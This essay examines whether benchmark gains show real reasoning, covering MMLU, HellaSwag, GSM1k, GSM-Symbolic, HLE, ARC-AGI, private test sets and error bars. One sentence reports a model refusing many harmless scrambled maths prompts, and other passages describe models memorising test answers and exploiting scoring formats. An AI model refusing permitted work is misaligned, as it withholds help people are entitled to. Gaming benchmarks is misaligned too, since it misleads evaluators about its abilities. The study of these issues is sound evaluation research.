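An adult can't work out which organ makes insulin by reasoning alone. Missing knowledge of this kind is probably the main reason the crowd workers scored so badly on MMLU, though some may also have rushed. A language model whose training data repeats the fact many times can answer without reasoning. The question about the shop requires two steps, but both questions count equally toward the score.

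Researchers who need to separate MMLU's knowledge questions from its reasoning questions have to sort them by hand. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), which compares knowledge and reasoning, uses 33 of the 57 subjects as tests of knowledge and leaves out the others as reasoning-based or unclear. Subject names can also be misleading. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from the subject "logical fallacies" in which the model only has to recall the name of a fallacy from its definition.

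Another way to check whether a test requires reasoning is to let the model write out its steps before it answers, which should help most where steps are needed. Wang and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points but made most models slightly worse on MMLU. According to *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), most of the benefit on either test comes from questions where an equals sign appears in the question or the model's response, which usually means mathematics. This evidence is indirect, since a model may make a short inference without writing it down, but it suggests that long chains of reasoning matter little for most of MMLU.

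Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for the same imbalance in 1,000 openly available models' answers to all 14,042 test questions. More than three quarters of the questions are outside science, technology and mathematics, and a model's total score follows its results on those questions more closely than its results on the rest. The top 50 models by total score exclude about 11 of the 50 best at science and mathematics. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures how well models retrieve facts.

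Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. They estimate a correlation of 0.965 across models between ability on the scientific questions and ability on the rest, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. They also acknowledge that dividing the questions by subject only roughly separates reasoning from recall, because college biology counts as science and formal logic does not. The total score is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two very different models is better overall, but it cannot show whether a two-point gain came from knowledge or from reasoning.

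MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning but doesn't isolate it either. When Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the test, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. The ten answer options may still contain clues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often choose the correct answer on popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. When the models had to write their own answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and another hard test, several models' rankings changed significantly.

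### HellaSwag without the passage

In the sample item about the ladder, a reader can pick A without seeing the first line, because the other endings make no sense in any context. Many real HellaSwag items share this weakness. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025, first released as *What the HellaSwag?*) audited all 10,042 items in the validation set, which most developers use as the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the flaws, and people checked a sample. The model agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

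The audit found wildly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the items. One such ending recommends a choice of four materials for a car seat, all of them vinyl. Wrong endings contained grammatical errors or typos in 68.6% of items, compared with 24.1% for right endings, so clean prose is a clue to the right answer. Other flaws make some items unfairly hard. More than one ending is correct in 8.0% of items, and the answer key doesn't give the best ending in 1.1%.

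Chizhov and colleagues then repeated the SWAG experiment with ten newer models. When they removed the passage and left only the four endings, the models chose the same ending as before for 68% of the items on average. Replacing the passage with meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results. All ten models correctly answered the same 18% of the items without the passage.

The 68% figure includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, so it does not mean that models can solve 68% of HellaSwag blind. The accuracies below, calculated from the study's breakdown of the answers, are more informative. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

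| Model | How it chose | Accuracy with the passage | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Most probable ending | 62% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Most probable ending | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Most probable ending | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Saw all four and named one | 86% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Saw all four and named one | 92% | 70% |

The passage matters, since removing it lowers accuracy by 15 to 36 points. But every model still scores far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model can get most of Qwen's 92% without being told what the man with the ladder was doing. HellaSwag therefore has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

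The way the test was built is a more likely cause than contamination. The wrong endings had to fool BERT, and today's models are much better than BERT at noticing bad writing. Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models also repeated many of their wrong answers, whereas a memorised answer would usually be right.

### Wrong answer keys and the real ceiling

If the key to a question is wrong, a model that knows the subject loses a point. To find out how common this is on MMLU, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. Where possible, the experts traced a question to its original source. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have one of five flaws:

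- The question is unclear (2.47%). One in econometrics refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere.
- The options are unclear (0.44%).
- No option is correct (0.62%).
- More than one option is correct (1.54%).
- The key gives the wrong answer (1.42%).

The flaws are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, including 33 with the wrong answer marked as correct. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all 100 questions, which put it eighth among ten leading models. On the 43 sound questions, it scored 93% and tied for first, though the ten models' scores ranged only from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions. More importantly, all ten had appeared mediocre at virology, with scores between 55% and 60% on the full set, mostly because of flaws in the test.

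Such flaws lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly, so a gain can remove a larger share of its real errors than the raw scores suggest. If about 6.5% of the answer keys were wrong and a perfect model never matched a wrong key, that model would score about 93.5%. A model at 86% would then have 7.5 points left to gain, not 14, so a rise to 90% would remove 4 ÷ 7.5, or 53%, of its real errors. Against a maximum of 100%, the same rise seems to remove only 4 ÷ 14, or 29%.

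That assumption is too pessimistic, because most of the 6.49% have flaws other than a wrong answer key. A perfect model can still get an unclear question right, and when two options are correct, it will pick the listed one about half the time. If it loses points only on questions with wrong keys, its maximum score is 98.6%.

| Highest score a perfect model can reach | Real errors at 86% | Real errors at 90% | Share of errors removed |
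|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no flaws) | 14 points | 10 points | 29% |
| 98.6% (only wrong keys cost points) | 12.6 points | 8.6 points | 32% |
| 93.5% (every flawed question costs a point) | 7.5 points | 3.5 points | 53% |

The true share is between 32% and 53%. This uncertainty matters more as scores rise. o3's 93% is half a point short of perfect under the lowest ceiling, but under the middle one, more than five points of its errors are real.

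Real models do sometimes match wrong answer keys, contrary to the assumption that nobody does. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, or better. They suggest that these models may have memorised the questions and official answers during training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore be a bad sign, because a model that has answered every sound question correctly can gain further points only by guessing or remembering the wrong answers in the key.

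### How common saturation is

MMLU and HellaSwag are both among the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined for saturation. By their definition, it is not enough that the top scores are too close together to tell the models apart. The scores must also be near the highest that seems attainable. To put a number on the closeness, they compare the best score with the fifth best:

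R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

The standard error is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. S is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger. Akhtar and colleagues class an S of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

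The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than it looks because the index does not take into account whether scores are near the maximum. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an S of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Their scores may have levelled off only temporarily, with plenty of room left to improve.

The index also assumes unusually large errors. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. For MMLU, this turns 14,042 questions into about 118. If the best model scores 87.4% and the fifth best 86%, as in mid-2024, S is about 0.90 and MMLU is very highly saturated. With the full number of questions, S is almost 0 and MMLU is not saturated. A large allowance for error makes sense because prompt wording and faulty answer keys add errors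 that don't shrink as a test gets longer. But the count of 29 depends on using the square root. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order changed little.

That order is enough for asking which design choices go with a longer useful life. Two stood out:

- Larger tests were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller standard error.
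- Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Tests in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the questions private did not seem to help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a modest difference that could be due to chance.

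Good design seems to delay saturation but not prevent it. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzles, as an expert-made benchmark that had not saturated despite years of exposure, but its third version is now saturated too.

### What the old tests are still good for

A test that is too easy for GPT-6 Astra may suit a much smaller model. HellaSwag is especially useful early on, because even small models score well above chance on it and improve steadily as they grow. On MMLU, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues found that every version of GPT-3 except the largest scored near chance.

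Developers need such early signals because a full training run is expensive. They often train several small models on different collections of text, compare them, and use the best collection for the large model. This works only if the ranking of the small models predicts the ranking of the large ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examines when it does, using 465 models and 30 benchmarks. In one comparison of 25 text collections, the small models' HellaSwag scores were too close together to give much confidence in their ranking. The study also found that a well-chosen subset of a benchmark's questions, sometimes less than half, can predict better than the full set.

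MMLU can still separate openly available models of middling ability, especially in its harder subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 such models from an archived public leaderboard. On most questions in high school mathematics and abstract algebra, the average model was more likely to be wrong than right. Paquin and Jain recommend separate scores for each subject, which would preserve differences that the total hides. Chizhov and colleagues think that HellaSwag can help produce a useful ranking when combined with other tests, but that nobody should use it alone to pick the best model.

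## Does a higher score on a reasoning test show better reasoning?

A new model's score on a reasoning test can rise for at least five reasons, and only one is better reasoning. Several can apply at once. Changing the questions should affect the score differently depending on the reasons for the rise, so experiments can partly separate them.

| Why the score rose | What would point to this explanation |
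|---|---|
| The model reasons better | The gain also appears on new problems of equal difficulty, including unfamiliar kinds |
| Its training data contained the questions | The gain shrinks on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty |
| Its developer trained it on similar questions | The gain holds on fresh questions of that kind but shrinks on other kinds |
| It knows more facts | The gain comes mainly from questions that need facts, and shrinks when both models can look them up |
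| It exploits the scoring better | The gain shrinks when the tester changes the answer format or the grader |

Training on similar questions is the hardest case to judge. A model trained this way has learned something real, like a pupil who has practised a hundred percentage problems, but the skill may not extend beyond the type of problem practised. Developers are also good at this kind of preparation. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

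### Fresh questions: GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024, the best models scored over 95% on it. They might have learned to reason about arithmetic, or their training data might have included the answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations with 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which hired writers produced without using a language model.

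The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also asked 19 people to pick out the one new problem from sets of five. These people were right 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

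The worst models still scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Each set had over 1,200 questions, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, and training on similar questions may explain some of the rest.

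Contamination inflated these models' scores but did not fully account for them. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems. A model whose score did not drop may also have seen the test problems in training, because a model that can already solve a problem gains little from having seen it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

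### Changed questions: GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, then used these to compare 25 models. Anyone who can work out the price of six apples can also do it for seven, so a model that reasons should score about the same on every version.

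Changing the names in the questions had little effect on average scores, but changing the numbers lowered them. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical altered version. The drop was negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o and larger for several small models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the bill to $24. The longest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, for a total of $18. The models' accuracy fell as the questions got longer. This is weak evidence that the models weren't reasoning, since longer problems also give people more chances to make mistakes.

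The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions like this, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, declined significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

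### Chance and ambiguous questions

Chance could explain some of these results. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the variation in scores between versions of the test as a sign of fragile reasoning. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini around 15. But each version has only 100 questions. For a model that solves 80% of them, chance alone gives each score a standard error of up to 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by up to 18 points, which is more than the gap for either model.

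The score on the original 100 questions is equally uncertain, so a drop of 3 or 4 points in a single model proves little, though chance can't explain a fall of 65%. The fact that 21 of 25 models did better on the originals is more persuasive, but they all answered the same originals. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the altered ones, most models would drop together. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the new numbers in similar ranges.

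Comparing each question with its own variant gives a more sensitive test. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 GSM8K problems with versions that change only the names or the way numbers are written, such as "60 percent" for "60%". It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but not the variant. A model that makes occasional random errors will also sometimes solve the variant but not the original, so flips show a real decline only if they outnumber these opposite cases.

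An added clause can also make a question ambiguous. Suppose a baker makes 60 rolls and burns five, and the question is how many rolls there are to sell. Both 60 and 55 are defensible, so an answer of 55 is not a failure of reasoning. The kiwi problem does not have this ambiguity. An average drop in score may mix the two kinds of question, so it is hard to interpret until someone has checked the individual questions.

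### The same experiments on newer models

Models newer than those in the GSM experiments cope better with such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Irrelevant context caused a collapse in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024, but not in its o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The weakness had not disappeared, though. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tried to use numbers from irrelevant sentences in its solution, but a single conversation doesn't show how often this happens.

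In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, weaving two problems together or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo each change. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy, while the accuracy of openly available models fell by up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception among the leading models because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts.

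That experiment is better evidence of how models handle strange text than of contamination. The scrambling leaves the numbers and the answer unchanged, so a model that unscrambles a problem it saw in training can still reproduce the answer. The large drops are also ambiguous, because Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit, and some models may have reached it while unscrambling the text.

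Easy questions can also reveal inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but on average they answered all four questions in a family correctly only 85.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

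Most of the gap between the two figures comes from small error rates compounding across questions. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that models solve one variant and fail the next because they don't understand the problem. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, such as counting objects in a picture, where extra thinking helped much less than it did on text. These failures matter to anyone who needs a dependable model, but they are mostly not failures of reasoning.

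### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

Higher scores on harder questions don't necessarily show better reasoning either, because hard questions often require rare facts. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions from GPQA, the multiple-choice science test on which GPT-5 pro scored 88.4%. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed it from its Intelligence Index because it considered the test saturated, but praised it as an exceptional test of scientific reasoning. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so a rise from 90% to 95% means about ten more correct answers. Even when scores were lower, any of the five explanations could have accounted for a gain. The questions had been public since 2023, they required specialist knowledge, and the right answer was always among the options.

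Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors submitted over 70,000 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Human experts reviewed only the roughly 13,000 questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. The organisers later looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Comparing a model's answers with and without search can help separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning.

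Choosing questions that current models fail makes the first scores low by design, so part of a later rise may come from questions that the screening models got wrong by bad luck. It also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that reasons correctly will seem to fail them. Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors but missed some. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, in a close review of 99 HLE physics questions that need multi-step reasoning, 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

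That error rate may not apply to the whole exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that only about half of the answers in a problematic subset were fully valid. Most of the question texts in that subset were sound, but more of the written explanations were invalid than valid.

HLE-Diamond, the cleaned version, has 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions, which makes it easier to distinguish the two abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie at 78% on reasoning and differ only on knowledge. On 500 questions, a score of 78% has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the tie doesn't prove that the two models reason equally well.

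The division is useful but imperfect, because a physics problem can require both a rare fact and a long derivation, and someone had to decide which half it belonged in. A new generation could also gain points just because its developer added image input. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, 272 questions include an image, and models that can't process images have to answer from the text alone. HLE-Diamond scores are also not comparable with the company's older HLE scores, which came from 2,158 text-only questions.

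### Unfamiliar problems: ARC-AGI

A more direct test of reasoning uses problems that depend on almost no learned facts and follow rules the model has not seen. This is the idea behind the three versions of ARC-AGI, the series Chollet started.

In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to slide the blue shape until it touches the red square. The solver then receives a new first grid and has to produce the second exactly. The rules are harder in version 2.

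Version 3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Scoring takes into account how many actions a model uses compared with people.

People do well on all three versions, but the human figures measure different things. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks of version 1. In version 2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. The usual human score of "100%" therefore means that every task is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all. For version 3, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 people, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

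The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on version 2. The figures below, from ARC Prize's *Results*, show how much models' scores have risen since.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
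| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Contamination is unlikely to explain the increase, because the foundation has not published the games used for these scores. Extra factual knowledge would hardly help either.

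Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation has published 25 games, and a developer could build thousands more in the same style without telling anyone. Success on one format can also be a poor guide to success on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have the same score on version 1 and are about 2 points apart on version 2, but they are 70 points apart on version 3. Differences in harness may account for part of that gap.

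The models' notes give some evidence of real reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model used its own compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its remaining steps. When it could also run code, it wrote a solver for the maze game, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It could have learned this method from practice games, but it still had to work out the rules of each new game.

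The harness also affects how large the improvement looks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in another harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% seems likely to have come from the Standard harness. If so, about 55 points of the 92-point gap reflect the difference between the two models under equal conditions, and the other 37 come from the change of harness. The foundation says it will now report both results, clearly labelled.

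### What cost per task adds

A model might solve a puzzle by finding the rule or by trying thousands of possibilities until one fits. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, but a high cost per task is a warning sign that the model is trying many possibilities. By contrast, the winning 2025 competition entry spent only $0.20 per task to score 24%.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on version 3 cost $18,817. The test used only some of the roughly 110 unpublished games, so the run cost over $170 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. People were far cheaper by this measure, but the comparison is rough because it is between the price of computation and a fee for someone's time, and both can change without any change in reasoning.

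Cost does not always rise with the score, either. In the Standard harness, a run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. A model that understands a game sooner can finish it in fewer turns, which may save more than the extra thinking costs.

Version 3 also counts actions, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence because it measures how much experience a solver needs. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This is evidence that the model didn't rely on blind trial and error within the games, but it doesn't measure how much relevant practice the model had beforehand. The foundation calls the result a noticeable step change but not proof of artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals that many real problems lack.

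### Private test sets

If only the testing organisation has the questions, they can't appear in a model's training data, and a developer can't keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. In September 2026, private questions or answers made up 40% of the Intelligence Index by weight, twice the previous share. The October version raised this to 60%, according to Artificial Analysis.

Keeping test questions private offers limited protection, because a developer can still train on similar tasks, and testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues sent the GSM1k questions this way, relying on their belief that companies typically don't train on such data. They kept back a few extra problems as a precaution.

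Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or clues in the answer options, and they can't repeat the run. Reviewers found the 16 faulty physics answers in HLE only because the questions were public. A private test with as many errors could misrank models for years, and readers would have to trust the organisation that runs it.

Some testers try to get the benefits of both publishing questions and keeping them private. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions so readers can judge a sample, and kept the rest private. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Delayed publication lets others check old results once the questions are no longer useful for new tests.

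The ARC Prize Foundation divides its tasks into public, semi-private and fully private sets. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results that the foundation obtained and verified on semi-private tasks separately from scores that entrants reported themselves on public ones. The foundation says it can't verify the self-reported scores.

A private set can also reveal contamination if the tester publishes scores on both the public and private questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones was probably trained on the public ones or tuned to them. HLE has a private set for this purpose, but Scale Labs doesn't report any model's score on it.

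## When is a gap between two scores large enough to mean something?

Suppose a new model scores 93% on a test and the model it replaces scores 90%. Even if neither model saw the questions in training, the three-point gap may come from chance, a more generous test set-up, or a scoring rule that magnifies small differences.

### Chance

The 200 questions on a test are a sample of the many that someone could have written on the same subject. A different 200 would have given each model a slightly different score. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the typical size of this variation, or standard error, is

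SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

A score of 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.1 points, and a score of 93% has one of 1.8. If the two models answered independent samples of questions, the standard error of the gap is √(2.1² + 1.8²), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, either side of the measured 3-point gap. The true gap could be anywhere from −2.5 to +8.5 points, so the new model may be no better than the old one. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many questions.

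A long list of tests makes false alarms likely. If two equally good models take 40 tests, about two of the 40 gaps will fall outside the range expected from chance.

### Comparing models question by question

When both models answer the same questions, as they usually do, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. The difference is zero on questions that both models get right or both get wrong, so the standard error depends on how often the models disagree. In each row below, the old model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and the new one 186.

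| Only the new model is right | Only the old model is right | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 questions | 13 questions | 2.8 points | −2.5 to +8.5 |
| 10 questions | 4 questions | 1.9 points | −0.6 to +6.6 |
| 6 questions | 0 questions | 1.2 points | +0.6 to +5.4 |

The first row shows roughly what would happen if the models' mistakes were unrelated, and its interval is as wide as before. In the last row, the new model solves everything the old one did plus six more questions, so the same three-point gap is stronger evidence of progress. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than the formula. If chance alone decided them, all six would go the same way in about one test in 32. In the title of a position paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against using the usual formula with fewer than a few hundred data points (cited in *How Much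 Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026).

Readers seldom have the models' answers to individual questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives them a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single model's score. In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a margin of about 4 points either way, so a three-point gap is still too small.

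### Repeated runs and grouped questions

A language model may also answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this second kind of noise, but not the noise from which questions happen to be on the test. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

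Repeats help most when combined with pairing. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must be 11 points apart for the gap to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging repeats lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller also estimates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which would reduce the number to about 730. Both figures assume that repeated runs or other methods have already removed the randomness in the models' answers. Many tests of long tasks are far smaller.

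A common mistake is to count repeated attempts as new questions. The table below gives margins of error for scores from Artificial Analysis under two extreme assumptions, using the numbers of questions and runs in its methodology. The smaller margin treats every attempt as a new question, and the larger one assumes that repeats add no information. Both treat each attempt as simply right or wrong and ignore pairing. Accounting for pairing would probably narrow them.

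| Comparison | Questions × runs | Gap in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 × 3 | 19 | 10 to 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, CritPt v2 hard subset | 40 × 5 | 11 | 9 to 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 × 3 | 4 | 9 to 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 × 3 | 4 | 7 to 12 |
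| Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra, HLE-Diamond knowledge questions | 500 × 1 | 8 | 6 |

The gap between OpenAI's two generations is larger than either margin. One rival's four-point leads over the other are smaller than both margins, so the scores give a software company less reason to prefer Claude Opus 5.5 than they appear to.

Some argue that small tests are acceptable when the tasks are too hard to guess. Wang partly agrees, because one solution to an important open problem would be convincing by itself. But once models succeed regularly, a small set of hard tasks must meet the same statistical standards as any other test.

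Questions that share material also make a test less precise than its length suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four projects.

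Published error bars often leave out some of these sources of noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical standard errors in language-model testing are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Effort and cost

Adding questions reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of different test conditions. The effort setting alone can change a score more than a new model generation does. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort ($0.98 per task) and 58 at maximum effort ($10.04 per task) on Artificial Analysis's October 2026 index. Claude Haiku 5.5, a lesser model in the same family, scored one point higher at maximum effort than Opus did at low effort. The gap between low and maximum effort was 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

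Developers usually publish a model's best score, which is useful to someone with a very hard problem and a large budget. A comparison at equal cost shows what a user gets for the same money. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 58 to 55 on best score. But GPT-6.1 Sol's 55 cost $1.27 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 for slightly less than that, so GPT-6.1 Sol leads by about 20 points at a similar cost.

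Comparing both scores and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) written per task helps to separate a better model from one that does more work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 6 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 but wrote about 40% more tokens per task, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer case of improvement. It scored significantly higher than its predecessor with roughly the same number of tokens, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

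Price is an imperfect measure of work because a company can change it at any time. OODA Loop reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for a similar score at launch, but each token cost 2.5 times as much. The new model therefore cost more for that score. A graph of score against cost, with a point for each effort setting, removes the need to choose one budget for everyone.

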